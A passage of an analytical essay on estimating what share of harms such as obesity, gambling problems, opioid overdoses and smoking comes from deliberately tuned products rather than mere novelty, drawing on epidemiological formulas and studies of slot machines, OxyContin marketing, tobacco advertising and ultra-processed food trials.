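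Because shares can overlap, we also cannot find one cause's share by subtracting the others from 100 per cent. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious, because a single case can have both a workplace cause and a dietary one. The 40 per cent estimate may still have been too high, but subtraction could not show that. Similarly, evidence that cheap food accounts for 80 per cent of obesity would not limit the share due to tuned recipes to 20 per cent.

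### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists call the proportion of cases that would be absent without some exposure its population attributable fraction. In the notation of the town, the exploiter's fraction is (Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)) / Y(1,1). Researchers can rarely observe the world without the exposure, so they often use a formula that Morton Levin introduced in 1953 for smoking and lung cancer:

PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

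Here p is the proportion of the population with the exposure, and RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Suppose that half the adults in a city eat a tuned snack every day, and that 30 per cent of them are obese, compared with 10 per cent of other adults. Then p is 0.5, RR is 3, and the formula gives 50 per cent. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 adults, 150 of the 500 who eat the snack are obese, as are 50 of the other 500. If the snack eaters had the lower risk, there would be 100 cases instead of 200.

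The calculation is right only if people who eat the snack would otherwise have been obese at the same rate as people who don't. Perhaps they have larger appetites and would have overeaten something else. Statisticians call this confounding and usually try to solve it by comparing people who are otherwise alike. However, putting the corrected relative risk into Levin's formula does not completely solve it.

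*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which 45 per cent of people have high blood pressure, which raises their risk of a disease by half at any given level of physical activity. Levin's formula gives 18.4 per cent as the share of cases due to high blood pressure, but the true share is 20 per cent. The formula is wrong here because people with high blood pressure are also less active, so the extra half applies to a risk that is already higher. Olli Miettinen's formula avoids the error by using the proportion of cases with high blood pressure, here 0.6, instead of the proportion of the population. Multiplying 0.6 by (RR − 1)/RR, which is 1/3 for a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, gives the correct 20 per cent.

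Misusing Levin's formula can also make exposures appear to overlap when they don't. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20 per cent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30 per cent have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula attributes 16.7 per cent of cases to the first exposure and 37.5 per cent to the second, a total of 54.2 per cent, although removing both would prevent only about 44 per cent. Counting the cases that each removal would prevent gives 11.1 and 33.3 per cent, which add up to 44.4. The discrepancy is therefore not a general property of attributable fractions, as the paper claims. It arises because the formula assumes that everyone without the first exposure has the baseline risk, when many of them have the second.

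Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, raises a more basic objection. A fraction estimates what would happen if an exposure vanished and nothing else changed, but real interventions change other things. Her main example is deaths due to obesity. Persuading people to eat well and exercise would affect mortality very differently from removing their fat by liposuction, even if both made them equally thin. "Removing the exploiter" is vague in the same way. If a law banned one tuned recipe, the confectioner might develop a legal one that is just as tempting, and the law would then prevent far fewer than 60 cases.

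Levine also points out that defining an exposure more broadly tends to increase its attributable fraction. In an extreme case, 100 per cent of breast cancer could be attributed to being over fifteen, which would not help explain the disease. The same problem applies to "exploiter", which is defined broadly enough here to include the generations of cooks who refined baklava. Including them could raise exploitation's share of obesity without any new evidence about food companies.

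### Interchangeable exploiters

Suppose ten confectioners divide the town's market between them. If one of them goes back to a plain recipe, most of its customers switch to the other nine, and the number of cases falls from 100 to 98. If all ten go back, it falls to 40. The ten single removals add up to 20 prevented cases, although the joint removal prevents 60. Single removals therefore undercount when causes can replace each other. They overcount when causes have an effect only together, as cheap sweets and tuning do.

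Philosophers call the extreme case overdetermination. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a candidate who wins an election by eleven votes to none. No single voter could have changed the result, so by a simple counterfactual test nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead find the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make one person's vote decisive, and set that person's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1). If five of the eleven had voted the other way, each remaining vote would have decided the election, so every voter has a responsibility of 1/6. This measure shows that a vote can matter even when changing it alone would do nothing. But it does not give shares, because the eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6, which is more than one. A Shapley calculation that takes the cheap sweets as given and treats the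 ten confectioners alike would assign each of them 6 of the 60 cases.

If any one of the town's ten confectioners abandoned its recipe, only two cases would be prevented, even though the ten together cause 60. An experiment that removes one brand or one app can likewise find almost no effect even where tuning causes most of the harm.

A cause can also bring forward an outcome that another cause would have produced later. A man might become obese at thirty from eating tuned sweets, when plain ones would have made him obese by fifty. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010), following earlier work by Sander Greenland and James Robins, would call him an etiologic case, because the tuning helped cause his obesity when it happened. He is not an excess case in a study that ends when he is fifty, because he would have been obese by then anyway. The difference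 Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), measured at fifty, is therefore zero for him, even though the tuning took away up to twenty years at a healthier weight. Gatto and Campbell warn that enough cases like his can make a real cause appear to have no effect.

### Differences between people and changes over time

Kevin Hall, a former researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Liebman in an interview for the magazine Nutrition Action that heritability accounts for 40 to 70 per cent of the variability in body size "between people in a given environment". He added that genes had not changed enough to produce the rise in obesity over the past half-century. Both statements can be true because heritability describes differences between people, not why the whole population has become heavier.

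If everyone in a country gained ten kilograms, the average would rise by ten, but the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the heritability of weight. In reality some people gain much more than others, and Hall thinks the new conditions caused the most weight gain in those who were genetically most susceptible, which is another interaction between genes and environment. Genes can explain much of who became obese even though changes in food explain why so many people did.

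A trait can be 100 per cent heritable and still be changeable. Lewontin's example is inherited metabolic disorders, some of which doctors can treat by changing the patient's environment. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow shanks in only one, and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that diet causes it. Both describe their own flocks correctly, but every yellow-shanked bird needed both the genes and the corn.

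The effect of exploitation can be hidden, as the effect of the yellow corn is for the first farmer. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, explains that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause, comparisons within that population cannot detect it and will find only signs of susceptibility. If every shop in a country sells the same tuned snacks, a researcher who compares heavy people with their thinner neighbours will learn a good deal about genes, and perhaps about income, but very little about the effect of the recipe. Such a study may find that tuning explains almost none of the variation in weight even if tuning caused most of the obesity. To detect its effect, researchers need to compare people who have the tuned product with people who don't, in different countries, at different times or in an experiment.

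Exploitation's share of the present level of obesity may differ from its share of the recent increase. A soft drink whose formula has stayed the same since 1970 may contribute to obesity today, but its formula alone cannot explain a rise since then. The rise would have to come from something that changed, such as the drink's price, the size of its bottle or the number of places that sell it.

### Stating a claim about shares

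A statement such as "exploitation causes 60 per cent of obesity" is too incomplete to be judged true or false. It first needs an exact outcome. Suppose that cheap sweets add four kilograms to a man's weight, the tuned recipe adds another four, and he was six kilograms short of the threshold for obesity. Each cause accounts for half of his extra weight, but removing either one would prevent his obesity. Thresholds cause the same problem in climate science. Jansma ran a simple climate model with fourteen factors and measured only the warming above a threshold of two degrees. The factors taken one at a time accounted for 108.85 of the 141.30 degree-years above that threshold, and the remaining 23 per cent appeared only when they acted together.

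The claim also needs an outcome measure, such as health or fitness, and a baseline, such as the diet of foragers or the supermarkets of 1970. It must specify what the comparison removes (one company's recipe, all tuning by all companies, or the product itself) and what stays in place. Adding a third cause to the calculation, such as self-directed search, raises the number of worlds to compare from four to eight.

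Finally, it should give a range, because researchers can only estimate Y(1,0), the number of cases in the town if sweets were cheap but untuned. If that number is between 30 and 55, the exploiter's share is between 45 and 70 per cent. A sound claim would then be that ending all recipe tuning, while keeping sweets as cheap and plentiful as they are now, would prevent between 45 and 70 of the 100 cases. This claim uses the same town before sweets became cheap as its baseline and counts obesity at age fifty as a harm to health.

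## Choosing evidence that can separate the two causes

Researchers can't observe Y(1,0), the number of cases there would be without the tuning, in a real town because the sweets there are already tuned. The best way to estimate it is to create the untuned version in an experiment. If that is impossible, they can look for a place that the exploiter reached late or not at all. Otherwise, the only evidence left is dates and company documents.

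Slot machines, prescription opioids and cigarettes are good test cases for these methods because each has a known industry behind it and researchers have studied all three closely.

### Taking a feature away

In a removal test, researchers undo the exploiter's adjustments to a novel product, keep the product itself, and measure what changes. Slot machines suit this design because a researcher can reprogram one feature without changing the rest.

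Many modern slot machines let a player bet on several lines at once. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, give the example of a player who bets 75 credits, five on each of 15 lines, and gets 30 back. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

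Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, used a realistic simulator that followed disguised losses with the usual cheerful sounds in one condition and with the negative sound of ordinary losses in the other. Gamblers tend to pause longer after a win than after a loss. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. Another experiment, *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, found that winning sounds led players to overestimate how often they had won, although most players preferred to have the sounds on.

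So the sounds help disguise the loss. But a laboratory session is short, and a slightly longer pause is not itself a harm, so these experiments don't measure how much money the sounds cost a regular gambler over a year. Trials that replace a ranked social media feed with a chronological one have the same design, and it is similarly unclear what their results show about longer periods of use.

Regulators can remove a feature for a whole country. In October 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission banned several features of online slots, including autoplay, very fast spins, and sounds or images that celebrate a return no bigger than the stake. The Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares data from a sample of companies for the six months before and after the ban. The proportion of sessions that lasted more than an hour fell from 7.8 to 6.9 per cent. But total sessions rose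 by a fifth, from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month, so the number of long sessions rose by about 6 per cent.

If slots would have become a fifth more popular without the ban, then the ban probably reduced long sessions. But it's hard to tell whether they would have, because no comparison group kept the old games, and the months before the ban were spring and summer while the months after it were autumn and winter. The ban also removed several features together, so we can't tell from these figures which of them mattered. Some players had never used the fast-play features, as the Commission points out, and others could get round the ban on split-screen games by opening a second game in another browser tab.

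In July 2006, Norway stopped its slot machines from taking banknotes, leaving players to use coins, and it later removed the machines altogether. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, studied the banknote change with school surveys of about 20,000 teenagers in each of three years. According to Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, teenagers gambled less after the change and showed fewer signs of problem gambling. The change has the form of a removal test, since the machines and games stayed in place. It is less clear whether a banknote slot counts as tuning, because it makes a game easier to pay for without making it more tempting.

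The government removed all the machines in mid-2007. Engebø and colleagues estimate that the share of Norwegians who played slot machines in a given year fell from 18.7 per cent before the ban to 1.5 per cent after it, including those who played the more restricted replacements. Some people switched to other games, but participation rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent on foreign gambling websites and from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent in bingo halls. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports instead that sports betting, online games and lotteries quickly filled the gap. The two accounts could both be right, because the surveys count anyone who gambled even once in a year, whereas treatment services see the heaviest gamblers, who may be most likely to switch.

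The 2007 ban removed the product and the tuning together, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the tuning, however complete its effect was. Banning sweets in the invented town would have the same problem.

### Varying features separately

A factorial trial varies two or more features independently, so it can measure interactions as well as separate effects. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, gave 32 students a choice of four slot games. Two games returned 115 per cent of the stakes over 100 spins and two returned 85 per cent. One game in each pair had losses disguised as wins and the other had none. This design lets researchers test whether disguised losses attract people to a losing game as much as to a winning one.

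Disguised losses affected which games the students chose, but every student had to play 100 spins. The trial therefore measured competition between games, and its results may be weak evidence about whether disguised losses make people gamble more overall.

Near misses on slot machines show how easily an experiment can vary something besides the feature that interests the researcher. A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon when three cherries would win. On an ordinary machine, it makes a win on the next spin no more likely than any other loss does. In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that near misses nevertheless keep people playing, at no cost to the machine's owner.

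Denis Côté and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments in support of Skinner's idea. Participants first played 48 spins, including 12 near misses and 9 wins, and then the machine stopped paying out. People who continued to see near misses played longer than people who saw only ordinary losses. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) noticed in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that every win in the opening phase had come directly after a near miss. In that phase, a near miss was followed by a win 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who had picked up the pattern had a good reason to keep playing.

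Another much-cited experiment varied the frequency of near misses and then removed both wins and near misses. People kept playing for an average of 5.9 more spins if near misses had made up 15 per cent of outcomes, 10.3 if 30 per cent, and 6.7 if 45 per cent. Pisklak and colleagues object that a few very persistent players can distort averages like these. In their own experiments, on pigeons and then on people, near misses did not make either species persist longer than losses that looked nothing like a win.

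Other results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In the review by Barton and colleagues, 10 of 11 studies found that near misses raised the electrical conductance of players' skin, a sign of arousal. Only three found that near misses made gambling sessions longer, and another three found no effect on how many times people played. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* records a replication with scratch cards in which near misses increased the urge to gamble, but not the number of cards people bought. Near misses clearly excite people, but the evidence that they make people gamble more is weak.

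### Where the exploiter came late or stayed away

Researchers couldn't give people an addictive drug in a laboratory and watch them for twenty years. But sometimes a law or an accident keeps an exploiter out of some places, and researchers can compare those places with the rest.

In January 1996 the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a pill containing a large dose of oxycodone, which is similar to morphine. The pill released its dose over twelve hours, but anyone who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted it to family doctors for long-term pain and falsely claimed that it carried little risk of abuse.

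OxyContin is only partly a case of exploitation as defined here. Purdue's claims influenced doctors' judgement more than they acted on any evolved drive in patients, and the high from a crushed pill seems to have been a by-product of the slow-release design. The case is useful here because the evidence on the drug's effects is unusually good.

Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) already required doctors to write prescriptions for such drugs on a special triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another and a state agency received the third. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's focus groups showed that few doctors in these states would prescribe OxyContin, and the researchers who ran the groups advised that it "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

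In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021), Alpert, Evans and colleagues compared the five triplicate states with the others. In 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person. Before OxyContin's launch, overdose deaths had been more common in the triplicate states, and rates in the two groups had followed similar trends. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had the higher rate.

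The gap kept growing, so a study that stopped after five years would have missed most of the effect. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the states without triplicate rules had 1.3 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year from 1996 to 2000, 4.5 from 2001 to 2010, and 7.8 from 2011 to 2017.

Over the whole period these states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. An estimated 4.21 of those deaths, or 34 per cent, would not have happened if the states had had triplicate rules when OxyContin arrived. For deaths involving opioids the figure is 45 per cent. Alpert and colleagues also extrapolate to a country without OxyContin, and calculate that the drug's introduction and marketing explain 79 per cent of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This figure is larger partly because it is a share of the rise rather than of all deaths, and partly because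 the triplicate states still had some OxyContin.

The five states could have differed from the others for some unrelated reason, so Alpert and colleagues ran several placebo tests, looking for differences where OxyContin should not have caused any. The triplicate rules mostly did not cover hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller, and its distribution was almost identical in the two groups of states. Deaths involving cocaine did not follow the same pattern as opioid deaths. Suicides did increase more in the states without triplicate rules, but that trend had begun before 1996. They also tested treating five of the other states as the triplicate ones, and no combination of five had such slow growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

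It is harder to tell whether the rules or the lack of marketing protected the five states. Indiana and Michigan had abolished their triplicate rules in 1994. If such rules had made doctors cautious for decades, these two states should have resembled the five, but their overdose deaths rose as fast as in states that had never had the rules. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main reason. They may well be right, but they had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. Indiana and Michigan also differed from the five in two ways at the launch, since they no longer required the paperwork and Purdue had no reason to avoid them.

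The comparison also does not separate the effect of the marketing from that of the drug, because doctors prescribed less OxyContin where Purdue marketed it less. To find the effect of marketing alone, we would need states where OxyContin was just as available but Purdue never promoted it, and there were none. The 34 per cent is therefore the share due to greater exposure to the drug and its marketing together.

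The opioid data also show how spillovers and substitution can mislead. Prescriptions for other oxycodone products rose in the states without triplicate rules, perhaps because Purdue's campaign made doctors more comfortable with strong opioids in general. A study comparing patients who took OxyContin with patients who took a rival drug would have missed this effect, because the campaign influenced both groups. In 2010 Purdue in effect ran a removal test when it replaced the original pill with one that was harder to abuse. Many people who had been misusing OxyContin switched to heroin, and fentanyl later became mixed into the heroin supply. Deaths after 2010 are therefore a poor measure of the harm the original pill had done, because taking a drug away from people who already depend on it is very different from never having sold it to them. Looking only at those deaths could lead someone to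 conclude that the pill had made little difference, or even that removing it was harmful.

Thomas (2019), in *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?*, used the staggered arrival of television in American cities to estimate its effect on smoking. Some cities got television years after others, partly because the federal regulator issued no new station licences between 1948 and 1952. From the beginning, television showed cigarettes in advertisements and in the hands of presenters such as Arthur Godfrey, who chain-smoked Chesterfields on his show. Thomas estimates that television increased the share of people who smoked by 5 to 15 percentage points, with an especially strong effect on those aged 16 to 21. About 60 per cent of the people in the survey had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, so television would account for very roughly a twelfth to a quarter of these smokers.

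This estimate covers everything viewers saw, so it can't separate the effect of advertisements from that of stars who smoked without being paid. Only the advertisements clearly count as tuning. The estimate also leaves out any effect of advertising that reached all cities alike, such as magazine advertising. Researchers have made similar comparisons using the iPhone, which only one American carrier sold at first, and food brands that tobacco companies owned.

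### What dates can show

When an exploiter arrived everywhere at once, researchers often compare how the harm and the industry changed over time. This comparison is much weaker evidence because new products and new ways of selling them tend to appear together.

In the late nineteenth century the American businessman James Buchanan Duke adopted James Bonsack's cigarette-rolling machine, which made cigarettes cheaper to produce. According to the Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), Duke used this advantage to market his brands aggressively, with low prices, attractive packaging, picture cards in the packs, sponsored public events and payments to shops to promote his brands. The machine and the low prices count as novelty, since they made cigarettes easier to get without making them more tempting. The packaging and picture cards look more like tuning.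 Because Duke introduced them all at about the same time, we can't tell from the growth of smoking that followed how much cheap cigarettes alone would have caused.

Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations. Duke's company dominated the American market in the early twentieth century, decades before television, so television advertising can't explain how machine-made cigarettes first became a mass product.

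Comparing behavior before and after a change can be misleading, even when the date of the change seems clear. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, and the companies' inflation-adjusted marketing spending fell by almost a quarter that year. By 1975 it was higher than before the ban, because they had moved the money elsewhere. So if smoking had stayed the same after 1971, that would not have shown that advertising was ineffective.

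A large marketing budget also doesn't necessarily mean a lot of tuning. In 2008 the five biggest American cigarette companies spent $9.94 billion on marketing, but about 84 per cent went on discounts, coupons and other ways of making cigarettes cheaper. Less than 2 per cent went on traditional advertising. Because most of the budget lowered prices, it had more in common with Bonsack's machine than with Duke's picture cards, by the definitions used here.

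Myopia (short-sightedness) is a useful comparison because it can arise without an exploiter. Li and colleagues cite a hypothesis that it develops when books and screens replace varied, moving sights such as animals and leaves. Myopia is less common among people who are active outdoors, which fits the hypothesis, but this could also be because short-sighted children prefer to stay in and read.

In myopia, the mechanism that goes wrong controls eye growth rather than motivation, and the child may have good reasons for wanting to read. Nobody gains by designing a page of print to make eyes grow badly. Opticians profit from myopia, but they don't design the books. A games company may design a game to hold children's attention and so add to their hours of close work, but a dull textbook held at the same distance would presumably affect their eyes in much the same way. Myopia therefore shows that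 a new product, a growing industry and a widespread harm are not sufficient evidence of exploitation.

### Intent and effect

Internal documents may show what a company was trying to do, but they are much worse at showing whether it succeeded.

Near misses on slot machines are a good example. Barton and colleagues describe how Kevin Harrigan and Mike Dixon examined manufacturers' design documents and found that some machines produce near misses far more often than chance would. Designers do this by weighting the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just above or below the winning line. Experiments have not reliably shown that near misses make people play for longer, so the designers, like Skinner, may have been wrong about their effect.

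Documents about a product's success also tend to come from people whose budgets depend on it. According to a legal complaint by the state of Massachusetts, the consulting firm McKinsey confirmed to Purdue that its sales visits generated opioid prescriptions. This is useful to know, but a sales department would welcome that finding whether or not it was true. Alpert and colleagues made better use of Purdue's documents. They used them to identify which states the company expected to be poor markets, then measured the effect using death records that Purdue had no part in writing.

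Tobacco companies had the opposite incentive in public. They argued that their marketing only moved smokers between brands and did not persuade young people to start. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that cigarette marketing does recruit young people and that the major companies knew it. The Surgeon General also concludes that marketing recruits young people, citing a review of studies that followed adolescents over time. Brand preferences are less decisive evidence. More than 80 per cent of young smokers preferred Marlboro, Newport or Camel, compared with just over half of smokers aged 26 and above. This difference could arise if marketing recruits the young, but also if it affects only their choice of brand, as the companies claimed. Thomas's television study is stronger evidence because it measures whether people smoked at all.

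A lack of intent does not rule out exploitation, because blind selection can favour a feature that nobody designed to exploit anyone. Losses disguised as wins might have become common on slot machines in this way. When a player bets on 15 lines, some payouts are bound to be smaller than the stake, and a machine that plays music for every payout will play it for those too. If such machines earned more and casinos kept them for that reason, then blind selection produced the exploitation, even if the first designer was only trying to make wins more fun.

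As part of its sales strategy, Purdue concentrated its representatives' visits on the doctors who already prescribed the most. The extra visits probably led those doctors to prescribe more, which would have brought them more visits. Purdue could follow this rule without understanding why a particular doctor prescribed so much. The rule also helps explain why the company still spent 44 to 71 per cent more per person on payments to doctors in the states without triplicate rules between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years after the last triplicate programme had ended.

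### A checklist for judging an attribution

These questions apply to any claim that exploitation, or novelty, caused some share of a harm:

- What did the study remove or keep out? It may have been one feature, all of the tuning, or the whole product.
- Were price and availability the same in both groups?
- What did people do instead, and did anyone count the harm from that?
- Did the study last as long as the harm takes to develop?
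- Could the tuning have influenced the comparison group too, through doctors, friends or other advertising?
- Did the researchers measure the harm itself, or only arousal, urges or a choice between brands?
- Is the figure a share of all cases or of the rise since a certain year, and what would have happened without the change?
- Did outcomes that the tuning should not affect stay the same?
- If the claim depends on intent, is there separate evidence of an effect? If it depends on a lack of intent, has anyone ruled out blind selection?

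## Obesity: abundance, by-products and engineered appeal

People in rich countries might have become fatter because they move less or because they eat more. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa to people in Norway and the United States. The participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these left the body over one or two weeks showed how much carbon dioxide each person produced, and therefore how much energy they used.

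People in richer populations used more energy in total because their bodies were larger. For a given body size, total expenditure was about 6 per cent lower in the most developed economies than in the least developed, but the energy used for physical activity did not differ significantly. The Hadza used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians. McGrosky and colleagues estimate that lower expenditure explains at most about a tenth of the extra body fat associated with economic development. They attribute the rest to what people eat and absorb. They did not measure food intake directly, but the participants' weights were fairly stable, so those who used more energy must also have taken more in.

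For 25 of the populations, McGrosky and colleagues also found published estimates of how much of the diet was ultra-processed. This category comes from Nova, a classification introduced by the Brazilian researcher Carlos Monteiro, and covers industrial products made mostly of cheap refined ingredients and additives, such as soda, packaged cookies and instant soup. Populations that ate more of these foods had more body fat, even after adjusting for age, sex, energy expenditure and level of development. Meat consumption was not linked to body fat.

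The estimates came from separate dietary studies, and McGrosky and colleagues say their data cannot establish causation. Even if ultra-processed food does make people fat, the correlation doesn't show whether the cause is novelty or exploitation, because several things change at once when a population starts eating these foods. They are cheap, keep for months, need little preparation and contain a lot of calories, and companies have tuned some of them to make people want more.

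### The case for abundance

Kevin Hall says in his interview with Liebman, published by the consumer group CSPI, that the United States grows 15,000 kcal (what most people call calories) of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, while most people need between 2,000 and 3,000. Farmers export much of the surplus, and much of the rest becomes animal feed or biofuel, but some becomes cheap ingredients for ultra-processed food. Hall traces this glut to government policies meant to prevent famine. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was still warning of mass starvation in America in the 1980s, when obesity rates were starting to climb. Officials who feared famine would presumably have encouraged farmers to grow more grain even if Americans had cared less for sweetness, so the glut counts as novelty.

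Food also became quicker to prepare. In *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003), the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro argue that this explains most of the rise in obesity. French fries are their best example. Before the Second World War, Americans ate plenty of potatoes, but mostly boiled, baked or mashed, because making fries at home meant peeling, cutting and frying them. Once factories could do this work and freeze the fries, people only had to heat them, and they ate far more. Convenience could increase consumption in this way even if frozen fries tasted no better than homemade ones.

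Cutler and his co-authors also calculate that the typical American needed only 100 to 150 extra kcal a day, roughly one can of soda, to gain ten to twelve pounds over about two decades. A fairly small change in convenience could therefore have been enough to cause the gain.

Obesity is also older than modern food engineering. In 1863 William Banting, a retired London undertaker, published his *Letter on Corpulence*, which became one of the first popular diet books. He was about five feet five inches tall and had weighed 202 pounds, a body mass index of about 34, where doctors now define obesity as 30 or more. He blamed bread, butter, milk, sugar, beer and potatoes. Banting could afford as much of these as he wanted, and no food company had tested them on consumers to find which version they would eat most. But bakers and brewers had been refining their recipes for centuries, so some of his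 food had already been made more appealing.

Cases like Banting's show that novelty without modern food engineering can produce some obesity, but not how much. As McGrosky and colleagues note, obesity was rare in the United States in the 1800s. By the 1960s most Americans could afford to overeat, but far fewer were obese than today, so something besides affordable calories must have changed since then. It could have been convenience, as Cutler and his co-authors argue, but companies were also changing the food.

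### The case for exploitation

Plentiful food does not always make an animal fat. In the podcast episode *The Science of How Food Both Nourishes and Harms Us* (The Leading Voices in Food, 2025), Hall describes how Tony Sclafani had trouble fattening rats on a high-fat diet. When Sclafani gave them a selection of supermarket foods, they gained a lot of weight. The host, Kelly Brownell, adds that the rats ignored ordinary rat pellets in the same pile. Rats share our liking for sugar and fat, though nobody had designed the supermarket foods for them. Those foods were also more varied than the pellets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recipes mattered.

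In the 1980s, American tobacco companies bought several of the largest food manufacturers. Philip Morris came to own Kraft General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco (Michigan Public, 2026). In June 2026, the *American Journal of Public Health* published a study by Laura Schmidt of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who used previously undisclosed company documents to examine how Philip Morris developed Lunchables, a boxed lunch for children. According to UCSF's *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026), the company used what it had learned from formulating cigarettes to make Lunchables as appealing to children as possible. The Examination reports that Lunchables sales reached $200 million in the first year.

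This is good evidence of deliberate design, but much weaker evidence about obesity. Lunchables also save parents the work of packing a lunch, and we can't tell from the sales figure how much of the demand came from that convenience or what the children would otherwise have eaten. Similarly, Milbank Memorial Fund's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Are Applying Tobacco Industry Methods to Drive Overconsumption* (2026) describes resemblances between the two industries in design, marketing and distribution, but the same methods can be much more successful in one industry than in another.

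The psychologist Tera Fazzino and her colleagues made a more systematic comparison. In 2019 they had proposed a definition of "hyperpalatable" food that depends on its composition, so that researchers would not have to ask people how good it tastes. A food qualifies if it has any of these combinations:

- more than 25 per cent of its calories from fat, and at least 0.30 per cent sodium by weight
- more than 20 per cent of its calories from fat, and more than 20 per cent from sugar
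- more than 40 per cent of its calories from carbohydrates, and at least 0.20 per cent sodium by weight

*US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (2023) compared foods from tobacco-owned brands with foods from other brands. Between 1988 and 2001, the tobacco-owned brands' foods were 29 per cent more likely to be hyperpalatable because of fat and sodium, and 80 per cent more likely because of carbohydrates and sodium. By 2018, both combinations were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

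The difference might partly reflect which brands the tobacco companies chose to buy. If it came from the companies reformulating the food, its later disappearance would fit blind selection, in which other companies copied recipes that sold well. But the study measured what the food contained rather than how much people ate, so it cannot show that the recipes made anybody heavier.

Hall doubts explanations that rely on malice. In the podcast he says that food companies would be just as happy to sell healthier products if they cost no more to make and sold as well. Diet soda, for example, is as profitable as sugared soda and leads to less weight gain. He may be right about motives, but a company willing to sell healthier food can still keep a saltier cracker because people eat more of it.

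### Five hundred calories a day

The best evidence that something in the food itself causes overeating comes from a trial at the US National Institutes of Health. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, had 20 adults live on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals in both diets offered about twice as many calories as the person needed and had nearly the same carbohydrate, fat, sugar, sodium and fibre. Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked.

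Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one.

This weight loss is evidence against the simplest case for abundance. Participants had unlimited free food, cooked for them, and still lost weight when it was unprocessed. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, found that they ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, because they chose foods with few calories per gram. Their appetites seem to have worked reasonably well even with unlimited quantities of this food. Abundance may therefore cause obesity mainly when certain kinds of food are plentiful.

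The trial also fits poorly with the simplest case for exploitation. Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, although we might expect food that companies have tuned for its appeal to taste better. Hall points out in the podcast that wanting food and liking it involve different pathways in the brain. A recipe might therefore make someone eat more without making the food more enjoyable, but the trial did not test this.

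The two diets also differed in ways that Hall and colleagues had not matched. They had matched overall energy density partly by dissolving fibre supplements in drinks, but drinks add weight to a meal and do little to fill people up. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram, against 1.06 for the unprocessed meals. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, and people may have eaten more of it to get the protein they needed, though Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake. Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals faster.

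The ultra-processed ingredients were also cheaper, at $106 a week for 2,000 kcal a day, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones. The price difference couldn't have influenced the participants, who paid nothing, but it would matter to a shopper.

### Four diets

Hall's team then ran a larger trial to separate energy density, meaning calories per gram, from hyperpalatability. Participants spent one week on each of four diets, in random order, and could again eat as much as they liked. In November 2024 Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented results from the first 18 of 36 people. The last column of this table adds up the differences he reported:

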